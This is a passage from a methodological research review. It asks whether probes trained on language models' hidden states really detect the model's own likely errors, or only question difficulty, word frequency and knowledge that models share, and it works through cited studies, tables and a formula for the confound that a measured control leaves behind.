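| Human difficulty: word counts | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty: length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Own success rate: hidden states | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
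| Own success rate: word counts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Own success rate: length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Much of a problem's human-rated difficulty can be predicted from its wording. Counts of individual words give scores of 0.72 to 0.74, perhaps partly because each contest has its own style. Length predicts almost none of the difficulty, so residualizing a mathematics probe on length would remove almost none of the effect of human difficulty.

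The hidden states predict human difficulty better than they predict the model's own success, but they improve on word counts more for success (by 0.15 to 0.19) than for human difficulty (by 0.09 to 0.15). This is weak evidence that the hidden states contain information about the model's chance of success that the wording does not.

The drop from 0.58 to 0.40 as GPT-OSS reasons more is harder to interpret, because some of it is probably an artifact of tied results. If every problem were scored only as right or wrong, and a share $p$ were right, even a perfect ranking would have a rank correlation of only $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$ with the results. Taking a majority vote over five attempts, GPT-OSS got 60% of the contest problems right at low effort and 84% at high effort, so this ceiling would fall from 0.85 to 0.64. A success rate over five attempts has six possible values instead of two, which raises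 the ceiling, but the ceiling still falls as the model gets nearly everything right.

### What happens to AUROC as reasoning increases

AUROC has no such ceiling, and it also fell. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict whether GPT-OSS's majority answer would be right, and the average AUROC over three mathematics benchmarks went from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. The separate results are less uniform:

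| Problems | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| Average of these three | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Contest problems with human scores | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME 2025, a contest with 30 problems. GPT-OSS solved 28 of them at high effort, so the probe's score of 0.375 there depends on how it ranked two failures. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. The researchers also suggest that a nonlinear probe can recover much of the lost signal, because its average at high effort is 0.76. That recovery also comes from AIME, where the nonlinear probe scored 0.858, while on MATH and GSM8K it did worse than the linear probe.

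The contest problems are much better evidence because the test set has 2,975 of them. On these, the AUROC fell by 0.10, so more reasoning makes success harder to forecast on some problems, although it made no difference on MATH.

### Why beating the human score is not controlling for it

Lugoloobi and colleagues then used the human difficulty score to predict GPT-OSS's failures on the contest problems. The probe had a higher AUROC than the human score at all three levels of effort. They conclude that the model encodes a kind of difficulty that differs from human difficulty and better predicts the model's failures.

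The comparison does show that the probe is not merely a copy of the human score. It doesn't show how much of the probe's accuracy would remain after controlling for that score, because a better predictor can still share most of its signal with a worse one. Suppose the probe's score has a correlation of 0.5 with correctness and the human score a correlation of 0.4. The probe then explains 25% of the variance in correctness and the human score 16%. How much they share depends on how closely the two scores are related:

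| Correlation between the two scores | Explained by the probe only | Explained by either |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 18% | 7% |

The probe does better by the same margin in both rows. But human-rated difficulty also explains almost two thirds of what the probe explains in the first row, and only about a quarter in the second.

For GPT-OSS, the correlation between the probe's predictions and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning effort to 0.45 at high effort. These correlations are consistent with the researchers' conclusion, but the part of the probe's score unrelated to human difficulty could be noise as well as information about the model.

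The missing analysis would measure how much adding the probe's score to the human score improves prediction, and the probe's AUROC among problems of nearly equal difficulty. It would be easy to run on the same data, with a column for each contest in case the scores are not comparable across contests. GPT-OSS failed about 485 test problems at high effort and about 1,180 at low effort, which should be enough for several difficulty bands.

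Two other studies report similar analyses, but neither settles the question. On one set of questions, Kirin found that hidden states raised AUROC by 0.153 over the model's token probabilities in the original analysis, and by about 0.05 when the baseline included question features. Kirin notes that this doesn't measure how much of the hidden states' information is about difficulty.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a much coarser control, the question's category. The three categories had success rates of 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%. The hidden-state probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline built from the prompt and category, a gap no larger than the variation between test splits. This result is discouraging for probes, but it compares separate predictors, so it has the same flaw as the contest comparison. It also uses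 accuracy, which can hide a better ranking.

### How well human difficulty predicts a model's accuracy

A good control has to predict the model's errors. Park, Kim and Kim (2026), in *KCSAT-ML*, provide the most detailed test of human difficulty as a predictor. They collected 664 mathematics problems from Korea's college entrance exam, 339 of which have national error rates. (The exam authority does not release these. A public educational broadcaster calculates them from answers that it collects from a large share of the students right after the exam.)

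Park and colleagues averaged each problem's accuracy over many models, with and without reasoning, and regressed it on the students' error rate and on the exam points, which reflect how hard the setters expected the problem to be. Without reasoning, the error rate explained 27% of the variance and the points 15%. With reasoning, the figures were 18% and 5%. The error rate is clearly the better predictor, at least on this exam, where every problem with an error rate is worth 3 or 4 points.

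They also fitted all five predictors below together, which explained 43.6% of the variance without reasoning and 41.5% with it. They then removed one predictor at a time to see how much worse the fit got.

| Predictor removed | Loss without reasoning | Loss with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| National error rate | 8.1 points | 10.8 points |
| Exam track or topic | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Length of the problem text | 3.8 | 9.1 |
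| Exam points | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Whether there is a figure | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The error rate contributes most in both columns, but only slightly more than length when the models reason, so a study of a reasoning model should control for both error rate and length. Exam points add almost nothing once the other predictors are in the regression, which suggests that studies with only a coarse difficulty tier may control poorly for difficulty.

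More than half of the variance remains unexplained. Some of that is noise, and some may come from curved relationships that a linear regression misses. But the target is an average over many models, so the remainder can't mostly come from knowledge that one model has and others lack. Much of it must come from features that make a problem hard for models in general. A probe could detect those features and still predict errors after controlling for all five predictors, without having found anything specific to the answering model.

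The error rates also depend on the form of the question. Of the 339 problems, 203 were originally multiple choice with five options, so students guessing at random would get 20% right. Only 9 of these 203 had an error rate of 76% or more, compared with 69 of the 136 short-answer problems. The exam setters may have made the short-answer problems harder on purpose, but guessing must account for some of the difference. The models were given all the problems without options. Two problems presented to the model in the same form can therefore both have an error rate of 75% but differ in difficulty, so a regression should include a column for the original format.

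### Why difficulty scores from model outputs are circular

Measures based on the models' own outputs predict accuracy far better than any of these five. Park and colleagues found that the length of the models' answers explained 50% to 56% of the variance, and disagreement between models explained 77% to 79%.

The figure for disagreement is circular. If a share $p$ of the models solve a problem, their disagreement is roughly $p(1-p)$, which is calculated from the same $p$ that the regression predicts. When the researchers measured disagreement under one reasoning condition and accuracy under the other, disagreement explained only 47% to 60%.

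If a probe study measures difficulty by the answering model's own success rate, controlling for difficulty removes what the probe should predict, and even a perfect probe would appear to have learned nothing. A score based on other models' results is less circular, but controlling for it can still remove knowledge the models share. Human error rates don't have this problem because they existed before anyone ran the models.

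### When students and models find different questions hard

Even an accurate human difficulty score can be a poor control, because questions that are hard for students may not be hard for a model. Li and colleagues treated 21 language models as a class of students, fitted the Rasch model to their answers, and compared the resulting question difficulties with those for real students.

| Exam | Rank correlation with student difficulty | Hardest third for students: share that over 90% of models solved |
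|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% |

Even for SAT mathematics, where the correlation is 0.39, student difficulty explains only about 15% of the variance in how problems rank by difficulty for models. On the medical exam, it explains less than 2%. Removing student difficulty from a probe would therefore leave most of what makes these questions hard for models.

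(These correlations are probably somewhat too low. Over 90% of the models solved about three quarters of the medical questions, and it is hard to rank questions that almost every model gets right. The SAT difficulties also have only three levels.)

On these exams, models often solved questions that students found hard, but at most 1.3% of the questions that students found easiest were missed by more than half of the models. Models can still fail spelling puzzles that people find easy. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words such as "data" and "papa" that over 80% of people found and models missed more than 92% of the time.

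In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), people did best on questions about images and worst on mathematics and reasoning. Across 19 question types, the rank correlation between human accuracy and the accuracy of 18 models was −0.64. A regression can use a negative correlation just as well as a positive one, but it needs a separate slope for each domain when difficulty for people predicts errors in one domain and success in another.

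*HUME* (2025) provides some evidence of closer agreement, reporting an average correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance. But that average is over 19 combinations of task and language, and a control for difficulty has to work for individual questions.

How well human ratings control for difficulty also depends on the model. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, the open model Aya Expanse 32B had an accuracy of 17.8% on puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong and 46.8% on those that all three got right. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three got wrong. On the Korean exam, when students' error rate on a problem was 10 points higher, the error rate of a small Qwen model with reasoning was about 9 points higher. The increase was only 1.4 points for GPT-5.1 and 0.1 points for Gemini 3 Pro, which got almost everything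 right.

Researchers who control for human difficulty should report how well the difficulty score alone predicts the answering model's errors. If its AUROC is only 0.55, controlling for it will hardly change the probe's performance, even if the probe detects only what makes questions hard for models.

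## Comparisons that hold difficulty fixed without rating it

All the controls so far need a measurement for each question, and even a precise human difficulty score can miss most of what makes a question hard for a model. Two designs avoid the need for such a measurement. One is to train another probe on a different model reading the same question, so that both probes have access to anything visible in the question. The other is to have one model answer the same question several times and compare its right answers with its wrong ones.

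### Another model's hidden states as the control

Ashuach and colleagues used three models of similar size: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. To predict each model's grades, they trained one probe on that model's own hidden states and further probes on the other models' hidden states. They took the hidden states from the last token of the question, so the probes predict errors before the model answers. If a probe on Gemma's hidden states predicts Llama's errors as well as a probe on Llama's own, the prediction doesn't depend on information that only Llama has.

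This is a stricter control than a small text encoder, but the other model, like a large encoder, has stored many of the same facts as the probed model.

On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage. On three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA), only Gemma's own probe had a reliable lead, of about 0.02 AUROC. Gemma's hidden states also tended to be the best at predicting the other models' errors, so its lead probably comes from representing questions better in general. On two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and the grade-school GSM1K, no model's own probe had an advantage.

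Gemma and Llama got the same result, both right or both wrong, on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. So a probe that detects whether Gemma has stored a fact will often predict Llama's result too. The probes' equal scores could therefore mean that they detect only question-side information, or that both detect stored knowledge that the two models mostly share.

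### Questions on which the models disagree

To separate these possibilities, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The Rasch model from the previous section shows why this is a clever choice. Suppose models A and B have abilities $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, a question has difficulty $\beta$ for both, and their results are otherwise independent. Then

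$$\frac{P(\text{A right, B wrong})}{P(\text{A wrong, B right})} = \frac{e^{\theta_A - \beta}}{e^{\theta_B - \beta}} = e^{\theta_A - \theta_B}$$

The difficulty $\beta$ cancels, so nobody has to measure it. Once we know that exactly one model was right, shared difficulty doesn't indicate which one, and a probe that detects only difficulty should have an AUROC of 0.5.

The table shows by how much the answering model's own probe outperformed the best probe on another model, averaged over layers. The first number is for all questions and the second is for disagreements. These figures come from a version of the experiment that added a larger model, Qwen 3 32B.

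| Answering model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.017 → 0.023 | 0.018 → 0.034 | 0.021 → 0.025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002 → 0.032 | 0.000 → 0.018 | −0.012 → 0.020 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.005 → 0.016 | −0.010 → 0.015 | −0.007 → 0.015 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.014 → 0.000 | −0.010 → 0.022 | −0.006 → 0.015 |

In the main experiment, without the larger model, the advantage on disagreements was statistically significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The paper reports the advantage as about 5% of the distance between the other probe's AUROC and a perfect 1. In AUROC, the advantage for the three original models is only 0.015 to 0.034.

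Working back from the published percentages gives AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 for the three models' own probes on disagreements, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 on all questions. So most of what these probes detect is common to the models, whether question difficulty or shared knowledge. Averaging over layers makes the private signal look weaker than it is, because the early layers contain almost none of it. With the best layer for each probe, the advantage is 0.030 to 0.081, but a model's own probe still reaches only about 0.53 to 0.59.

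The advantage is near zero in the early layers, becomes reliably positive a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, and grows in later layers. This is roughly the pattern to expect if the private signal comes from retrieving a stored fact.

A probe's better performance on the model's own hidden states might also come from familiarity with a name. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its named entities and nouns, gave the model a sentence listing them, and trained probes on the resulting hidden states. These probes kept 54% of the original probe's margin over chance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. If a name is common in one model's training text and rare in another's, a probe that detects familiarity would do better on the model's own hidden states without detecting whether the model has stored the particular fact.

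In mathematics, a model's own probe had no advantage even on disagreements. The authors suggest that the structure of a problem determines its difficulty, and that any model can represent that structure. But timing may matter just as much. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens of working on a mathematics problem and only 32 tokens on a factual question, and the hidden state comes from before any of it. Whether a model will make a slip in its fourth line of algebra may simply not be settled yet. (The GSM1K results are also noisy, with only 142 to 216 disagreements for each pair of the original models.)

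### What selecting on disagreement distorts

Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on all the questions and used the disagreements only for testing. In the disagreements, Llama is right exactly when Gemma is wrong. If the control probe had been trained on them, it could have learned to detect from Gemma's hidden states when Gemma will be right, and to predict the opposite for Llama. Its success in predicting Llama's correctness would then have come from Gemma's private signal about its own answers.

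Training on all the questions creates the opposite problem. Suppose models A and B each get half the questions right, they get the same result on 80% of the questions, and each model's hidden states contain a memory signal that matches that model's result 70% of the time. B's signal then matches A's result 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), so a probe trained to predict A's results from B's hidden states learns to use it. On questions where the two models' results differ, that signal predicts A's result incorrectly 70% of the time.

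| AUROC for predicting A's grades | A's hidden states | B's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on all questions | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Trained on all, tested on disagreements | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Trained and tested on disagreements | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The true private signal is the same in all three rows, but A's advantage is 0.08, 0.40 or zero. In the middle row, half of the 0.40 is a penalty on the control, which scores below the 0.50 that a probe with no information would get. A gap on disagreements is still evidence of a private signal, because the penalty arises only if hidden states contain one, but the size of the gap is much harder to interpret. In the real data, the other model's probe scores about 0.48 to 0.56 on factual disagreements, so the penalty is either small or mostly offset by question features that still help.

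The paper also considers a different objection, that disagreements are simply harder questions on which probes behave differently. It argues that such a shift should lower both probes' performance equally, whereas the other model's probe gets worse by more. This argument doesn't address the penalty, which also affects only one of the probes.

Difficulty doesn't always cancel out. The published figures imply that Llama's own probe scored only about 0.4 on the MATH disagreements, which is worse than guessing. This could happen if Llama's accuracy falls more slowly than the other model's as problems get harder. Llama would then win mostly on the hard problems, and a probe that detects easy problems would rank the disagreements backwards. The Rasch model rules this out by assuming that difficulty affects every model's odds in the same way.

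Grading errors are also concentrated in the disagreement set. If the grader misjudged a random 3% of each model's answers, it would create false disagreements on almost 6% of the questions where the models really agree. These false disagreements would make up about a quarter of a disagreement set containing 20% of all questions, and no probe could predict them. This pulls every AUROC toward 0.5 and makes a real advantage look smaller.

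A cleaner test would apply the conditional probing described earlier to all the questions, with B's hidden states as the baseline, and measure how much adding A's hidden states improves the prediction. It would not require selecting questions by their results, and it would work even though B's hidden states are a good guide to most of A's answers. Ashuach and colleagues trained each probe on only one model's hidden states, so this figure can't be calculated from their results.

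### Models trained to predict each other's errors

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison without probes. They fine-tuned whole language models to predict, from a question alone, whether a given model would answer it correctly. The questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The table gives AUROCs for three pairs of models.

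| Answering model | Predicts itself | Predicted by the other model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.763 | 0.732 (Llama 3 70B) | +0.031 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.753 (Qwen 2.5 72B) | −0.006 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.730 | 0.737 (Llama 3.1 8B) | −0.007 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.728 | 0.703 (Qwen 2.5 7B) | +0.025 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.719 | 0.751 (Qwen 3 8B) | −0.032 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.756 | 0.714 (Qwen 2.5 7B) | +0.042 |

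Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness. One model in a pair may be the better predictor, which helps it in one row and hurts its partner in the other, so the fairest summary is the average over the two rows. The averages are 0.013, 0.009 and 0.005, all in favour of self-prediction, but with about 3,500 test questions they are small enough to be noise. They are also close to what we would expect from the full-set results above. Xiao and colleagues did not test disagreements separately, so shared knowledge could be masking a private signal here too.

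When the predictor could also read the answer, its knowledge of the subject mattered much more than whether it was predicting its own errors. Qwen 2.5 72B, the stronger of the two large models on MMLU, predicted Llama's errors with an AUROC of 0.875, while Llama predicted its own with an AUROC of 0.788. A predictor that sees the answer is largely grading it, which is another reason to prefer forecasts for this comparison.

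### Asking models how confident they are

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested 20 models for "individuated metacognition", their term for a model's ability to judge its own chances on a particular question, beyond what any model could judge and without working out the answer. They asked each model whether it could answer each question in six benchmarks, yes or no. For every pair of models, they then correlated the difference in confidence with the difference in results. A positive correlation means that the model that is more confident about a question is also more likely to be the one that gets it right.

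The correlation was only 0.037 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set turned into a general-knowledge test by removing the passages. It disappeared among models of similar accuracy. A strong model that often predicts it will be right will look well calibrated next to a weak model that often predicts it will be wrong, even if neither model's predictions separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong.

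The correlation remained after this check on the MATH problems, averaging 0.072, but it came mostly from pairs of one reasoning model and one ordinary model. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first, so their confidence was an assessment of a finished answer.

Moran and Whiting also compared models' confidence with a consensus of all the models. GPT-4o's own confidence, averaged over 20 samples, predicted its SQuAD results with an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.751 for the consensus. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 0.622 and 0.750. The consensus predicted results better in six of the seven cases and almost as well in the other.

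Even the shared signal weakened after removing questions on which nearly all the models agreed, in either their results or their confidence. Across SQuAD questions, the correlation between the main factor behind confidence and the main factor behind performance fell from 0.591 to 0.230. Some of that drop is automatic, because removing the easiest and hardest questions narrows the range of both factors.

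These results count against choosing between models by asking each one how confident it is. They are weaker evidence about probes, because a yes-or-no answer omits degrees of confidence and a hidden state may contain information that is missing from the model's stated answer.

Other studies have used a second model as the control for predicting behaviour in general, and their results disagree. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, after training on the same examples, predicted each other's behaviour as well as their own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers predicted its behaviour better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Neither result is about correctness, so both have limited bearing on error prediction.

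Other models' errors can also measure difficulty. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, defined a problem's difficulty as the share of a panel of models that got it wrong, excluding the model under study. (This exclusion is important. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) matched questions on a count that included the answers it was comparing, so it treats its adjusted figure as a lower bound.) With all eight models included, the panel's error rate correlated with human difficulty labels at only 0.354 on one set of contest problems and 0.535 on another, so it captures a good deal that human ratings miss.

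Bao and colleagues measured semantic entropy, which is high when a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Its correlation with the panel's error rate was about 0.51 on both sets. Among problems the model had answered correctly, the correlation was still 0.40 on one set and 0.48 on the other. A model's uncertainty therefore partly reflects how often other models get a problem wrong, even when its own result is the same.

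### Several answers to one question

The second design keeps the model fixed as well as the question. Language models usually choose each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Suppose a probe's score for answer $j$ to question $i$ is

$$s_{ij} = q_i + a_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ depends only on the question. When we compare two answers to the same question, $q_i$ cancels, and with it length, answer type, frequency, human difficulty and every question feature that nobody thought to measure.

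Kirin applied this to Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The questions are synthetic logic puzzles that list facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model answered each question four times, writing out its reasoning first. Kirin used only the hidden states for the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and excluded answers that had reached a conclusion by then, to avoid the leak described earlier, in which most answers had already stated the right conclusion.

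The ordinary comparison across questions comes first because it shows what measured features can do. The main test has 1,164 questions, with 735 held-out answers, of which only 59 are wrong.

| Baseline | Baseline alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Increase (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Token confidence and six question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

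Token confidence is based on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. The six features are the prompt's length, the number of steps in the proof, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option is correct. A developer wouldn't know the correct option for a new question, but Kirin included it because the hidden states often reveal it even when the model goes on to choose another. Together with token confidence, the six features predict errors as well as 24,576 numbers from inside the model do.

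The two rows use different procedures because Kirin found a fault in the first. The combined probe had compressed all its inputs with principal component analysis, which replaces many columns with the few directions along which the data vary most. A handful of baseline columns contribute almost nothing to the variation among 24,576 others, and in one earlier run they kept 0.011% of the weight. The combined probe was therefore effectively the hidden-state probe, which is why "both" equals "hidden states alone" in the first row. The increase of 0.153 is the difference between the scores of two separate predictors (0.683 − 0.530).

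The corrected procedure compresses only the hidden states and adds the other columns afterwards. Without the correction, the second row would have shown an increase of about 0.002 (0.683 − 0.681), and a reader would have concluded that the hidden states added nothing to the question features. The fall from 0.153 to 0.053 isn't entirely due to the new features, because the procedure changed at the same time.

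It is uncertain whether the 0.053 increase is real. Whether its interval excludes zero depends on how the software breaks ties when it divides questions into groups for cross-validation. Across 31 random ways of breaking ties, the increase ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16. This variation is not very surprising with only 59 wrong answers. Kirin calls the result unresolved, as the analysis plan required.

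The comparison within questions is clearer. In 73 held-out pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the hidden-state probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, with an interval of 64% to 83%. The baseline did so 52% of the time, because its question features are identical for both answers and only token confidence can differ. Across all 237 available pairs, each scored by a hidden-state probe that wasn't trained on that question, the right answer scored higher 71% of the time. Question difficulty can't explain the probe's results, because both answers in a pair are to the same question.

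### What still differs between two answers

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question controls for the question's features, but the answers can still differ in other ways, including how late the model reaches them. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the model reached the right answer later than the wrong one. The probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of these 185 pairs, but in only 52% of the remaining 52 pairs. Ranking the answers in each pair only by which would take longer to reach would give an AUROC of 0.781, higher than the probe's 0.709 on the same pairs.

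The probe may be detecting that the model is about to rush to a conclusion, and Kirin notes that the results fit this explanation. That would be information about how the model is handling the problem, but it would not be evidence that the hidden states encode whether the conclusion is true. The 52 remaining pairs are too few to rule out a modest signal of that kind.

The same information was visible in the text. A simple classifier based on word and character counts, using only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, chose the right answer in 75% of the 73 held-out pairs. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same text, chose it in 72%. Neither used the hidden states. The probe beat DeBERTa within questions by 0.096 on an earlier set of puzzles, but not on that set's held-out pairs. Within-question studies therefore need a text baseline as much as ordinary studies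 do.

The result has not yet carried over to other settings. On 2,000 GSM8K problems, the probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs, with an interval of 45% to 61%. This is compatible with no signal or a weak one, but not with one as strong as in the logic puzzles. The model got about 95% of these problems right, so only 93 problems had both a right and a wrong answer. An earlier GSM8K test seemed to have many more errors, but most came from cutting answers off at 224 tokens. Doubling the limit raised the share marked correct from 61% to 94% of the answers that gave a readable result. On logic puzzles with a sister model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the probe scored the right answer higher in 57% of 102 pairs, which also leaves open whether there is a signal.

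Two answers to the same question can also differ in whether the model judges them to be right. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled eight answers to each question from four models, kept one right and one wrong answer per question, and averaged the difference between their hidden states to get a direction for correctness. Lu then had the models judge their own answers, and compared right answers that the model had judged wrong with wrong answers that it had judged right. The direction usually scored these wrong answers higher than the right ones, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874 for that reversed ranking. Each test applied a direction fitted on mathematics to questions about film actors, or the reverse.

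A direction trained only on correctness, with the question held fixed, may therefore mostly detect the model's judgement of what is correct. Lu also selected cases in which that judgement was wrong, so any probe that relies on the evidence behind it will do badly on them, however useful the probe is elsewhere.

### Why repeated answers cannot test a question-only probe

The second design can't test most of the probes in earlier sections, because they use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which is the same for every sampled answer to a question. A question-only probe therefore gives right and wrong answers identical scores, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC within questions is exactly 0.50. Even a perfect probe would get this result, because if a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the best possible forecast before it generates anything is 70% for every attempt.

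The within-question result from the logic puzzles is thus evidence about the first tokens of reasoning, not the prompt. Kirin tested the prompt's last hidden state across questions, where adding it to the question features improved prediction by 0.026 (−0.010 to 0.058) on the puzzles and 0.012 (−0.093 to 0.122) on GSM8K. Neither increase is distinguishable from zero.

Getting two different hidden states from questions with the same content requires changing something other than the sampling, such as the wording or the model. The pairs of alternative names for the same person, discussed under pretraining frequency, change the wording. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection…*, compared different models that draw a box around an object described in words. Their error score compares the box a model draws with a box predicted from its hidden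 state just before it begins drawing. When one model was right about an image and another had boxed the wrong object, the score correctly identified which model had erred in 60.8% of cases. Cui and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing their main results, and they describe the signal as largely about the item.

The same comparison would work for question-only probes. For each question that Llama got right and Gemma got wrong, one would check whether Llama's probe scores its hidden state higher than Gemma's probe scores its own. The two scores would need a common scale, such as each probe's percentile over all questions. The penalty described above would not arise, because neither probe would use the other model's memory. Ashuach and colleagues already have 1,588 to 2,320 suitable TriviaQA questions for each pair of their original models. One rival explanation would remain, since Llama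 may be better than Gemma on some subjects and worse on others, and a probe can learn this from the training grades. Training two text encoders, one on each model's grades, would show how much of the result this could explain.

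## How badly measured controls bias what remains

Comparing several answers to one question can't test a probe that reads only the question, so researchers usually have to control for a proxy for the confound, such as page views. The part of the confound that the proxy misses then looks like knowledge inside the model. *How do causal assumptions work?* (2026) gives the example of income, which people often misreport. Adjusting for reported income therefore removes less of the confounding than adjusting for actual income would.

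### One wrong label in five

In the worked example, the model got 80 of 100 questions about common subjects right and 30 of 100 about rare ones. A probe that detected only whether the subject was common had an AUROC of 0.75 on the pooled questions and exactly 0.50 within each band. Suppose the researcher puts a random 20% of each band's questions into the wrong band.

| Recorded band | True band | Right | Wrong | Probe score |
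|---|---|---|---|---|
| common | common | 64 | 16 | 1 |
| common | rare | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| rare | common | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| rare | rare | 24 | 56 | 0 |

The recorded common band has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 64 × 14 = 896 of them, and the scores tie in 64 × 16 + 6 × 14 = 1,108. The recorded rare band has 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 16 × 56 = 896 of them, and the scores tie in 24 × 56 + 16 × 4 = 1,408.

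$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{common}} = \frac{896 + 554}{2{,}100} \approx 0.69 \qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{rare}} = \frac{896 + 704}{2{,}400} \approx 0.67$$

Both should be 0.50, because the probe still detects only frequency. But each recorded band now mixes common and rare subjects, and the probe can distinguish them.

The increment in AUROC from adding the probe's score is wrong too. The recorded band alone predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.65, and adding the probe's score raises this to 0.75. A researcher would report an increment of 0.10 for the probe, even though its only information is the feature the researcher tried to control for.

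Coin flips would be 50% accurate here, so labels that are 80% accurate have a correlation of only 0.6 with the true bands. A proxy's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the quantity it stands for. It equals the square of that correlation, which is 0.36 here.

### A formula for the leftover confound

Let $F$ be the true log frequency, $P$ the proxy, $s$ the probe's score and $y$ correctness, all scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. $F$ has a correlation of $\rho$ with $s$ and $\gamma$ with $y$. The probe has no other signal, so the correlation between $s$ and $y$ is $\gamma\rho$. If the proxy has reliability $\lambda$ and its errors are random, $P$ has a correlation of $\sqrt{\lambda}\rho$ with $s$ and $\sqrt{\lambda}\gamma$ with $y$.

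Regressing correctness on the score and the proxy together gives the score a coefficient of

$$\beta = \frac{r_{sy} - r_{sP}\,r_{Py}}{1 - r_{sP}^2} = \frac{\gamma\rho - \lambda\gamma\rho}{1 - \lambda\rho^2} = \frac{\gamma\rho(1-\lambda)}{1-\lambda\rho^2}$$

The right answer is zero. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the coefficient is:

| Correlation of score with true frequency ($\rho$) | No control | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.8$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
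|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0 |

Psychologists generally accept a reliability of 0.8 for a questionnaire. Here it leaves a third of the original coefficient when $\rho$ is 0.7 and more than half when $\rho$ is 0.9. If the probe reads frequency perfectly, as in the worked example, the formula reduces to $\gamma$ and the control doesn't lower the coefficient at all. (The AUROC fell from 0.75 to about 0.68 in that example only because each recorded band has a less even mix of common and rare subjects than the full set.)

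Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, derive the same bias for variables in any units. It depends on how strongly the true confound affects the outcome, how large the proxy's errors are, and how closely the predictor tracks the proxy. They simulated two studies with equally good proxies (a reliability of 0.8). In one, the predictor tracked the true confound almost exactly, and the regression estimated the predictor's effect as 3.48 when the truth was 2.4. In the other, the predictor tracked the confound less closely, and the estimate was 3.32 when the truth was 3.0. Both studies had nearly the same standard errors and results from a standard sensitivity analysis, so a reader could not have told from these that one study was much more biased.

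Researchers who compare layers should report how closely the probe's score tracks the proxy at each layer, which is easy to measure. The measure is the slope from regressing the standardized score on the proxy, divided by the variance left unexplained. The layer where this ratio is largest keeps the most frequency signal after the control. An apparent peak in "knowledge" halfway through a network could therefore be a peak in how well the layers encode fame.

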